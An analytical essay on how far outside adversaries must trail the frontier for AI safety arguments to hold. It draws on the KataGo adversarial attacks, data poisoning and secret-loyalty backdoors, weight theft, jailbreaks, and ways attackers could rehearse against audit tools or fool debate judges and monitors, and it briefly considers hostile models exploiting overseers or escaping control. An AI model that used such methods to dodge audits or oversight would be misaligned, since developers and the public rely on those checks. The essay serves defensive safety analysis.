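# How large a capability lead must safety arguments assume about outside adversaries?

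## What does it mean for a safety argument to assume a lead?

A safety argument is a reasoned case, with stated assumptions, that an AI system will not cause serious harm in a given setting. Many such arguments assume that the developer has a lead over outsiders. They hold only while nobody outside the project can search effectively for ways to make the system fail.

The board game Go offers an unusually clear case. KataGo, a program published in 2019, plays far better than any human, and for about three years professionals and enthusiasts played against it and used it to analyse their games. Nobody is known to have exploited a serious hole in its play during that time. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, could query KataGo's network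 on any position, and learned only from its own moves. Trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo often failed to detect until one move before the loss. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

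KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for longer, and it won 47% of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, still beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting.

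Suppose someone had written a safety argument in 2021 claiming that KataGo would not lose to weak players because it never had. The evidence was good, but the conclusion also depended on nobody running the kind of search that could find KataGo's failures. That premise was true until 2022, when KataGo was no worse than before but somebody used a better search tool. The lead that matters here is a lead in finding failures, and an attacker can be very good at that while being very bad at the task itself.

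### The assumption and its terms

Safety engineers call a formal, documented safety argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case for AI must include some statement about outsiders. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires the developer to specify the scope in which the case is valid, and treats who can access the model, and how, as a key part of the setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) has developers justify such assumptions before they turn to the model's behaviour. Its example is the claim that nobody can steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

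*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer defending an AI assistant against novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer recruits a red team to attack the system, and the safety argument depends on its members being more competent on average than the novices. The red team keeps searching for attacks after release, and when its results point to rising risk, the developer has one month to fix the problem, a stand-in for however long the fix would really take. The argument does not cover a foreign intelligence service, or a novice who has acquired a tool that searches better than the red team does. The second case is the more likely way for the argument to become outdated.

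Developers rely on a lead because they lack proofs. Cryptographers can prove that some schemes are secure under stated conditions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, observes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that no comparable proofs exist for the algorithms in wide use, and that researchers have repeatedly published defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. A developer can only show that a search of a certain strength found nothing bad enough to matter. To conclude that the system is safe, the developer must also assume that outsiders will not mount a stronger search while it is in use. If a system could withstand attackers as capable as itself, a possibility that Paul Christiano and Wei Dai debated in 2016, a much smaller lead would be enough.

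An outside adversary is a person, group, state or AI system outside the developer's control that tries to make the developer's system fail. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen in order to make a system fail, even if the system behaves well on ordinary inputs. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date, and the public frontier is the highest capability among released models. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

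The available lead is how far outside adversaries trail the frontier, measured in time. It varies by adversary. A rival laboratory may not trail at all, while a lone hobbyist may trail by years. The required lead is the shortest lead at which a given safety argument still holds. It depends on the system's margin (the capability level of the strongest attacker it withstands, minus the frontier's level at deployment) and its holding time (how long it must withstand attack before it is replaced or no longer needed). A safety argument fails when the available lead is shorter than the required lead.

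### Four channels of attack

Inputs at run time are the most exposed channel because an attacker needs only query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Every customer of a public system has this access. NIST calls an attack black-box when the attacker has little or no other knowledge of the system, white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, and grey-box anywhere in between. Black-box attacks on classifiers typically succeed within a thousand queries. Inputs can also be physical objects, and researchers have fooled road-sign detectors with black and white stickers. If a system reads web pages or email, an attacker may not need an account, because they can plant text where the system will later read it.

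Cutting off queries gives only limited protection because attacks transfer. An attacker can build or download a substitute model, find inputs that break it, and try the same inputs on the real target. Wang and colleagues found that their attacker, trained only against KataGo, beat two other superhuman programs in 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Finding the flaw took thousands of processor-days, but a Go expert on the team then learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer assistance.

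Attackers who use training data must act before the model is finished. They need to insert or alter some of the examples the model learns from, and when developers collect text from the open internet, publishing a web page can be enough. A few hundred malicious documents can create a backdoor, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports, and defending against them takes far more work. A backdoor is a hidden response to a trigger, so the attacker usually also needs run-time access to present the trigger. The timing matters for the lead because an outsider has to beat the developer's filters on the day of collection, and later improvements to those filters do nothing for a model that has already learned from the bad documents.

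An attacker who has a model's weights can run it in private, try as many inputs as the hardware allows, compute exactly which changes to an input affect the output, and retrain the model to drop its refusals. Anyone with an internet connection can get the weights of an open-weight model, while getting those of a closed model takes a break-in or a dishonest employee. Once an attacker has the weights, the developer loses its usual remedies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, and that people who hold the weights can often undo refusal training easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of such risks irreversible once weights are out. Theft is also the only event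 that can erase a lead overnight, because a thief with enough hardware to run a stolen frontier model has caught up with the frontier, at least until the developer trains a successor.

Finally, an attacker can target the staff who judge the system's outputs, approve its actions or hold the passwords. This requires no access to the model, and a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into revealing credentials) may be enough. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that humans are open to extreme manipulation by other humans, and cites cult members who gave up their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives. Developers now hand major parts of safety and oversight to AI systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, and an AI overseer is itself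 vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

Greater access to a model can make up for an attacker's lack of capability. An attacker who has the weights may succeed with methods that would fail through a customer account. For the same model and the same harm, a developer who publishes weights therefore needs a longer lead than one who does not. A single figure for the required lead means little unless we know what kind of access it assumes.

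### Months, money and index points

People measure leads in months, in computing power or money, and in points on a capability index, and these units give quite different impressions of how far behind the same followers are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. AISI compares models on hacking tasks and records what they cost to run. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, to find the earliest date on which a closed model reached each open model's level.

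| Follower and leader | Months | Computing power or money | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 (Epoch AI) | released nearly 6 months later | about one eleventh of the estimated training computation | 1.8 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (AISI) | released 5 months later | $0.28 against $12.50 per task | comparable on short hacking tasks |
| GLM-5.2 and the closed frontier (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months behind at its own level | not measured | 9 points below the best closed model |

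Leads measured in months and in points diverge when the frontier advances unevenly. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but by then the best closed model was 9 points ahead. A lag in months measures the time since a leader reached the follower's current level, so a sudden jump by the leader widens the gap in points without changing the lag. AISI's estimate that the leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind in hacking skill is therefore compatible with the judgment of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, that GLM-5.2, the best of them at its release, is "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Converting between the units is also unreliable. Epoch AI puts the average gap for 2026 at four months or 8 index points, and likens those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months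 apart.

Measured by price, the lead can reverse. On tasks that both models solved every time, one Opus 4.5 solution cost about as much as 45 from DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help attackers who search for adversarial inputs, because they make many attempts. Help Net Security puts the success rate of prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in a model's input, at about 50% when the attacker gets ten tries. But repetition has limits. In AISI's long simulated break-ins, where a model must chain dozens of steps, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not itself at the frontier. The price comparison also uses advertised prices, which may differ from what an attacker pays.

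An index also suits this purpose poorly because it averages over many abilities and may barely include the relevant one. The program that beat KataGo would have ranked very low by any measure of Go strength. Even lags in months vary with the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 4 months in general capability as of May 2026 and 6 to 7 months in hacking as of October. Published comparisons cover only models that somebody has released or let outsiders test. They miss what a developer keeps in house, which makes the true lead longer, and what a state keeps in house, which may make it shorter.

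A lead should be measured in the unit that determines whether the safety argument fails. A developer who relies on patching holes within a month needs to know how many months pass before a new attack tool reaches attackers. A developer whose evidence is a long and expensive red-team search should worry about how cheaply someone else could run a bigger one. Even a large advantage in computing power may not be enough, since a sevenfold advantage did not protect the Go program KataGo. If the argument claims that attackers cannot carry out a particular step, the lead should be measured by how capable their tools are at that step.

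### Hostile models and dominant developers

Whether the developer's own model is hostile is a separate problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* stresses that a well-intentioned model can still be tricked into doing harm, and a hostile model is dangerous even if every outsider is decades behind. Cutting a system off from the internet keeps outsiders away from it, but doesn't stop a model from exploiting the weaker AI systems its developer uses to train and check it, because those systems have to interact with the model. A lead over outsiders doesn't help either, since the hostile model may itself be the most capable system. If a hostile model escapes its developer's control, however, it becomes an outside adversary, and possibly a very capable one.

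A lead for safety also differs from a lead for dominance, which is large enough to overpower or dictate to rivals. The same FAR.AI essay considers a world in which AI systems stay vulnerable permanently, where one possible outcome is that a single system gets far enough ahead to defend itself against everyone else. The essay describes this as perhaps preferable to constant conflict between AI systems, but adds that concentrating power this way would carry its own risks. A safety argument usually requires much less, only that the people who would attack one system stay behind for as long as it is in service, which might be a few months. Two equally capable laboratories can both have such a lead if neither attacks the other, even though neither dominates anyone. Dominance also doesn't guarantee safety. The first attacker that Wang's team built beat KataGo, with KataGo's look-ahead search switched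 off, in 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo.

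## Which safety arguments depend on outsiders being weaker?

Nearly all safety arguments depend on outsiders being weaker, but in different ways. An alignment scheme is a method for making a model behave as its developer intends. Most schemes use helpers, which are people or other models that train the main model or check its work. An outsider who corrupts a helper can spoil the main model without tampering with it directly. Developers are more explicit about outsiders in their published safety frameworks, where they name the attackers they mean to stop but rarely say how far behind those attackers have to stay.

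### Six alignment schemes

Developers commonly train a model to score well with a reward model, which is a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. An outsider can seldom query the reward model, but could take a job as a rater. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, and that outside vendors vetted them. A malicious rater could prefer answers with insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the question. If enough such ratings reached the reward model, the main model would learn to write insecure code in response to that phrase and still earn excellent scores. Checking raters against one another should catch a malicious rater acting alone, but would be much less effective against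 a group who had agreed on their answers beforehand.

In imitation learning, the developer trains the model to reproduce demonstrations of good work, without using a score. An attacker would target the demonstrations, because a model that imitates perfectly will also imitate any planted ones. The difficulty of the attack depends on where the demonstrations come from. If the developer pays experts to write them, the attacker has to get hired or break in, which is much harder than planting pages on the open web.

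Iterated amplification starts with a model that imitates a careful person. The developer lets this model split a hard question into parts and hand them to copies of itself, trains a new model to imitate the group's answers, and repeats the process with the new model. If one of the parts is to summarise a web page, whoever wrote the page can include text that makes the copy reading it return a false answer. Copies further up the question tree will then build on that answer without seeing the page. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that a single adversarial answer could "infect" the rest of the tree. If this happens during training, the damage lasts because the next model learns to imitate the infected answer. Supporters hope that amplification can instead make the group harder to fool than any one copy, which is called security amplification.

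In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the developer rewards the winner. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. An outsider would attack the judge through any outside evidence the debaters can quote. A forged document might mislead the judge, but an honest debater has good reason to challenge it, so the forgery has to fool that debater too. If the judge is a model and the attacker has its weights, the attacker can also search for strings of text that change its verdict and plant them in the evidence. The developer would then reward the wrong debater or, if it uses debate to check decisions after release, approve the wrong decision.

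Adversarial training depends most directly on outsiders being weaker. The developer searches for inputs that make the model fail, either directly or by building an attacking model, and trains the main model to handle them. Outsiders need only be able to submit inputs, and they succeed if they find failures that the developer missed. Attackers kept beating the Go program KataGo this way after each repair. Training can also make the developer's search less effective at finding failures without fixing the model. FAR.AI cites a 2017 experiment in which networks trained on slightly altered inputs came to resist the usual attack methods but still failed on altered inputs made using a different network. A developer who tested only with the usual methods would have concluded that the training had worked.

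Auditors look for bad behaviour or hidden goals in a finished model. They may question it, or use interpretability tools to examine its internal activity for signs of problems such as deception. An outsider who has planted something in the training data can best prepare for the audit by obtaining the audit tools, or building similar ones, and practising. The attacker trains a small model with the same planted behaviour, audits it, and adjusts the method until the audit finds nothing. If the method also works on the real model, the developer releases a sabotaged system that has passed its audit. An audit is therefore much weaker evidence of safety against an attacker who has the tools and computing power to practise.

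### FAR.AI's risk matrix and what it leaves out

FAR.AI's essay rated most of these schemes in March 2023. Its main concern was that the model in training would exploit its own helper, so it rated each scheme on the model's ability and incentive to do so. It rated learned reward models and debate high risk, because the training itself rewards the model for finding the helper's mistakes. Iterated amplification got a medium rating because the copies know their own weaknesses very well but gain nothing by exploiting them. Imitation and auditing tools, a category that included adversarial testing, got low to medium ratings. The essay calls these ratings subjective.

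Outsiders can also exploit the helpers' weaknesses. If a reward model gives high marks to gibberish, it does so no matter who wrote it. FAR.AI says the model's ability to exploit a helper depends on its computing resources and its knowledge of the helper, and an outsider's ability depends on the same two things.

The incentive ratings don't carry over to outsiders, because an outsider who wants the released product to fail doesn't care which scheme produced it. Access also differs, since a model in training may interact with its reward model millions of times, while an outsider may never get to submit anything to it. Imitation is among the most exposed schemes when the demonstrations come from the web, even though it looks fairly safe in the matrix. An outsider with a copy of the auditing tools can practise against them as much as the hardware allows, whereas the matrix makes these tools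 look fairly safe because the model cannot practise against them by trial and error. The matrix is therefore little help in judging which scheme needs the longest lead over outsiders.

These components also differ in how long they must withstand attack. A reward model used only during training must do so for weeks or months, and nobody can use it against the developer once training ends. A judge or interpretability tool kept as a monitor must do so for as long as the main model is in service. FAR.AI counts adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, and it put the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35%. If nobody does, these schemes would permanently need weaker attackers or some way to tolerate successful attacks.

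### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can let an outsider control a model's behavior, or even its goals. In a simple version, the attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse when the prompt contains a password. A more ambitious attacker could try to give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or government. Auditors might notice the loyalty in ordinary use if it is always active, but if it needs a password, it stays dormant in every test that omits it, and nobody can try every possible string of text.

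The possible harm grows as developers hand more of their own work to models. A chatbot with a secret loyalty can give slanted advice, but a model that writes training code and selects data for its successors could pass the loyalty on to them, and the attacker would then not need to poison anything else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that, once models can automate AI research, developers make a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into them, "deliberately or inadvertently", or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

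Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separately claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It gives this claim less than a page, compared with about twelve pages for the claim that severe misalignment is unlikely to have arisen unnoticed. A short argument may be adequate while models have limited control over their successors, but it would probably have to be longer once they have more. It would have to cover everybody who can get data into training, and show that the developer's filters and audits are better than those people's methods of hiding what they add.

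Spot checks are weak evidence that nobody has planted malicious examples in a model's training data. Anthropic reports in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data against its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A more recent re-run also flagged nothing. These results are reassuring about widespread problems, but a sample can easily miss a small attack. If an attacker had planted 250 examples among a million, reviewers who read 1,000 at random would have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one, and would still have to recognise it.

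Complete records would help more. Anthropic aims to centralise records of all its critical development activities by January 1, 2027, and to use AI to search them for signs that insiders, attackers or AI models have manipulated training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company will also experiment with waiting two weeks before using a frontier model to train later ones. The wait gives auditors some time to find a problem before the next model inherits it.

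Defenders against poisoning do have one advantage that they lack against adversarial inputs, which is that they move last. The attacker has to commit before training ends, while auditors can examine the finished model and examine it again when they have better tools. A poisoner therefore has to anticipate future audits. A developer with even a modest lead in auditing may catch what its filters missed, provided it looks before the model has done much damage.

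### The attackers that developers name

Developers often describe how well they protect model weights from theft using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker that the system can probably stop |
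|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's attackers range from an amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days to a top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion and years of preparation. RAND judged that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need government help to do so. Because the levels refer to kinds of attacker, and attackers' tools improve, a company that reached SL3 in 2024 and changed nothing could fall below it once criminal syndicates acquired the methods that state agencies had used before.

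Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a set of safeguards that the company introduced in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that it did. The safeguards against theft target non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted hacking by states, but excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically.

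That version also narrowed the promise about insiders. Anthropic records that the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and that the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. The company reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, who would more likely get one through a jailbreak (a prompting trick that gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. This is reasonable if a thief keeps the weights private, but one employee could give everyone an unguarded model by stealing the weights and posting them online.

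The ASL-3 measures against misuse assume a less skilled attacker, one with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The blocking classifiers, models that screen inputs and outputs, initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because experts told it that weapons projects take a long time and require repeated help. It did not try to block every commonly available fact. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks.

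In the report on these safeguards, Anthropic calls publicly available universal jailbreaks its most important threat. A science graduate may be unable to find a universal jailbreak, but can copy one that an expert has published. The developer therefore needs a lead over the most skilled person willing to share a jailbreak, and the eventual user's skill hardly matters.

A safety argument must also correctly identify who counts as an outsider. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where 50,000 raters had around 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web. These raters didn't need a jailbreak, so the safety argument depended on the vendors' background checks rather than the strength of the classifiers. The Next Web also quotes Anthropic's admission that many of the vendors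 could not screen out even the less capable kind of attacker.

Anthropic's policy has since changed considerably. In early December, the company still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as the newest. That version distinguishes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the assumed attacker is stronger for more capable models. For models that help people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, developers should be able to argue that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous. For models that could replace scarce experts in creating new weapons, the assumed attacker is a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. For models that could automate AI research, the assumed attackers include users backed by top-tier states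 and malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive.

For the last two groups of models, Anthropic says this would probably require security roughly in line with SL4. But on RAND's scale, SL4 stops a leading state's standard operations and may fail against its top-priority ones, and the weights of a model that automates AI research would surely be a top priority. Anthropic seems aware of the gap, since its plans include research into "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". Under its recommendations, a developer could also stop treating rivals as potential thieves if a credible safety regime binds them. A treaty or regulator would then provide some of the protection that a technical lead provides now.

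One clause does mention a lead. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This makes sense for competition between developers, which the clause is about, because pausing alone achieves less when others are close behind. It is less suited to a safety argument that relies on weaker outsiders, because the commitment lapses as rivals catch up, when some of the attackers are likely to be catching up too. Anthropic separately promises to match competitors' safety measures if all of them can make strong arguments, and says that it may pause in other circumstances.

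OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also built attacker classes into their frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and can reach "Critical" by enabling experts to develop new ones. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security of about SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and about SL4 for those that could automate AI research. Neither company specified how many months attackers had to be behind it.

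Old safeguards can also become inadequate when a model improves, even if attackers stay the same. A jailbreak of a more capable model is more useful to an attacker and does more harm, so the developer has to make one harder to find. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed new model releases by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as quoted by Johnson. Anthropic could extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

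### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues go further than the frameworks by calculating how much risk remains. Their hypothetical developer has specialists write a representative set of harmful requests. Red team members then try to get the assistant to fulfil them, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). This produces a curve for each member, showing how many requests they had got the assistant to fulfil after a given number of hours.

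Banning the red team's accounts would make these curves erratic, so the developer leaves the accounts open and adds hours to a member's total for each ban they would have received. The number of hours added per ban is the time it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, measured in a separate test. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

To turn hours into risk, the developer needs two more estimates, which draw on surveys of experts and tests of what the model can do. They are the chance that a novice succeeds after a given amount of work, and the amount of work that novices are willing to put in. In simplified form, let *n* be the number of novices who make a serious attempt each year, which the authors define as one lasting more than two weeks. Let *f(t)* be the share of them prepared to spend *t* hours, *p₀(t)* their chance of success without the assistant,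 and *p₁(t)* their chance with the safeguarded assistant. Then:

added successes per year = *n* × Σ *f(t)* × [*p₁(t)* − *p₀(t)*]

Safeguards reduce *p₁* because time spent evading them leaves less time to work on the weapon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hundred novices try each year and each spends 500 hours. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without the assistant and a 1% chance with an unguarded one, so releasing it unguarded would add 0.9 successes a year. If safeguards take 300 hours to evade, and the remaining 200 hours give a 0.3% chance, the added risk falls to 0.2 successes a year. If somebody then publishes a tool that cuts evasion to ten hours, the added risk rises back to nearly 0.9, even though the model and the novices are the same.

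The calculation depends on the attackers' strength mainly through those 300 hours, which the developer measured on its own red team. The red team only has to be better than the novices on average, but one gifted attacker who publishes a method reduces the hours for everyone. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer watch social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, buy those whose price falls to what a novice might pay, and update the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours.

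They also require a limit on the harm that could follow in the next month or so if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. This makes the argument less dependent on a lead. If a month without effective safeguards would do little expected harm, the developer can tolerate an unexpected breakthrough by outsiders and fix the problem afterwards. If the model is so dangerous that an unguarded month would be intolerable, the developer can't meet this requirement and has to be confident that the breakthrough won't happen.

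Red teams have become much stronger since that paper. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. Across eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic says its larger ambition is to stay "ahead of even state-sponsored threat actors", but it compared the system with bounty hunters, so how the system would do against a state's team is still unknown. The estimate of 300 hours could also quickly become obsolete, since an outsider who built a similar system would need only a day or two of computing. Anthropic says it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against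 future attackers.

In the table below, a lead counts as stated only if the argument explicitly requires the defender to be stronger or faster than the attacker.

| Argument | Assumed attacker | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | cannot supply enough dishonest ratings | implicit |
| Imitation | cannot plant enough bad demonstrations | implicit |
| Iterated amplification | cannot corrupt the answer to any important sub-question | implicit |
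| Debate | cannot fool the judge and the honest debater together | implicit |
| Adversarial training | searches no better than the developer did | implicit |
| Auditing | cannot rehearse effectively against the audit | implicit |
| ASL-3, theft of weights (Anthropic) | non-state groups, excluding sophisticated insiders | implicit |
| ASL-3, misuse (Anthropic) | people with basic technical backgrounds, using any jailbreak they can find | implicit, with repairs in days to weeks |
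| Version 3.4, automated AI research (Anthropic) | users backed by top-tier states, and all insiders | implicit for attackers, stated for competitors |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025), biological risk | novices at "High", experts at "Critical" | implicit |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025), theft of weights | from opportunistic professionals to standard state operations | implicit |
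| Misuse safety case (Clymer and colleagues) | novices with less than $30,000 | stated: a more competent red team and one month to respond |

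## Can a system withstand attackers as capable as itself?

If a system could withstand any attacker no more capable than itself, a developer at the frontier would need very little lead, because outsiders could not break the system until they were more capable than it. The evidence is mostly discouraging. Weak attackers have repeatedly beaten superhuman Go programs, and the UK government's testers have got past the safeguards of every AI model they have tried. But the best-defended models now take experts hours to break instead of minutes, and developers have begun to train them against attackers of roughly equal ability.

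### Christiano's standard and Dai's objections

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this standard in a 2016 online exchange with Wei Dai, a software engineer known for his work on cryptography. Dai hoped that controlling AI would not literally require robustness to adversarial inputs. Christiano answered that it depends on the adversary. He would be content with a system safe from adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing resources. He saw little point in asking for more, since a sufficiently powerful adversary can always break in physically, and one smarter than the system can probably find some computational equivalent of a break-in. Ordinary security holes worried him because attackers don't need to be much smarter than the defender to exploit them.

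Much depends on what is "available" to outsiders. If they can afford only a hundredth of the developer's computing power, a system that meets the standard has room to spare. But computing power gets cheaper and training methods improve, so the best AI outsiders can build will be smarter next year than this year. A system that meets the standard at release will eventually stop meeting it unless the developer keeps improving the system.

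Dai replied that he knew of only two ways to make a computer system secure, and that a limit on the attacker's intelligence didn't seem to help with either. He seems to have been right about the first, which is to prove that attacks will fail. Cryptographers assume a limit on the attacker's computation, then show that anyone who broke the scheme within that limit could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be very hard. Nobody has a comparable definition of an adversary that is "not smarter" than the best AI of its day. A proof could limit the adversary's computation instead, but it would then have to cover every program within that limit, including programs far cleverer than any that people know how to write.

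The other way to withstand such attackers is to find and fix the system's weaknesses before they do. Christiano thought that adversarial training, with red teams searching for failures, was the only serious candidate. Dai objected that a red team finds only the kinds of failure it is equipped to find, and that someone with the same computing resources but different skills may find others. He saw no hope against adversaries even slightly smarter than the developer, because the developer has to find every weakness that those adversaries could.

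Suppose, as a toy example, that a system has ten serious flaws. The developer has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, and an equally good attacker then has a 90% chance of finding each flaw that remains. If the two searches are independent, the attacker has about a 61% chance of finding at least one flaw the developer missed, so matching the attacker's ability isn't enough to protect the system. But if the developer can run three independent searches, each as good as the attacker's, that chance falls to about 1%, and it is barely higher even if the attacker finds every remaining flaw. Dai's conclusion is therefore too strong if the developer can run enough independent searches.

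Independent searches are hard to get, though. If the developer's three searches use similar tools, they will tend to miss the same flaws, so the second and third will add little. For the same reason, an attacker who uses a copy of the developer's tool will find few flaws that the developer missed. A developer should probably worry more about an attacker with a different method than about one with a slightly better version of the developer's method.

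Dai also pointed out that somebody has to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophic failure, and that a human judge will not recognise every kind. This matters much more for failures that are hard to check. It is clear whether a Go program has lost, and fairly easy to check whether an AI assistant has leaked a password, but much harder to check whether a long piece of advice is subtly biased.

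### Security amplification

Christiano hoped that security amplification, which builds on iterated amplification, would make bad inputs steadily harder to find without anyone having to discover what they are.

He measured a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. He assumed that every overseer, whether a person or a model, is vulnerable to some inputs. These might be threats, tricks, or arguments that are far more persuasive than they should be. A model that learns to imitate a person will inherit that person's weaknesses.

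In each round, many copies of the overseer share the work on an input, and no copy sees all of it. One copy might see a single word and answer the others' questions about it, while another knows only that there is a sentence made of several such words. The copies choose how to describe what they pass on, and can choose partly at random so that an attacker can't predict the descriptions. This is very slow, so a faster model learns to imitate the group and becomes the overseer for the next round.

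One of Christiano's examples is an overseer who fails on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". An attacker can beat a single overseer just by typing the phrase, but to beat the group of copies it has to create a situation in which one of them is likely to come up with the phrase itself, even though the copies deliberately vary what they write. Christiano expected this to be quite a bit harder.

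He wanted each round to multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input. Doubling the difficulty each round would make a bad input about a billion times harder to find after 30 rounds, whereas adding one day of work for the attacker each round would add a month.

Christiano gives a fuller argument in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines somebody with no hostile intent picking questions at random, and lets *μ(Q)* be the probability of their picking question *Q*. The complexity of the question is then:

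*k(Q)* = −log *μ(Q)*

With logarithms to base 2, a question that turns up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that turns up once in a million has about 20. Suppose the simplest attack on a single overseer has complexity *kᴬ*, and the group can split any question into simpler ones until it reaches a lower complexity, *k⁰*. The group can then keep splitting an attack until every piece is simpler than *kᴬ* and therefore harmless. A successful attack on the group must be more complex than *kᴬ*.

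The pieces are simpler than the original question only if they reveal little about it. Many questions could lead an overseer to ask when some event happened, so this piece is common and therefore simple. Christiano considers the case where half of the random questions are themselves pieces of other random questions. He finds that if each question has *N* pieces, a piece is simpler than the original as long as nobody who saw it could guess the original with a probability above 1/(2*N*). With 16 pieces, each has to leave out about 5 bits of information.

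People could test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano estimates that each person could generate about 200,000 questions a year. He thinks people deliberately looking for attacks would find them at least ten to a thousand times as often as people picking questions at random. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful overseer, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where between those two numbers, or about 27 to 100 bits, the attacks would start.

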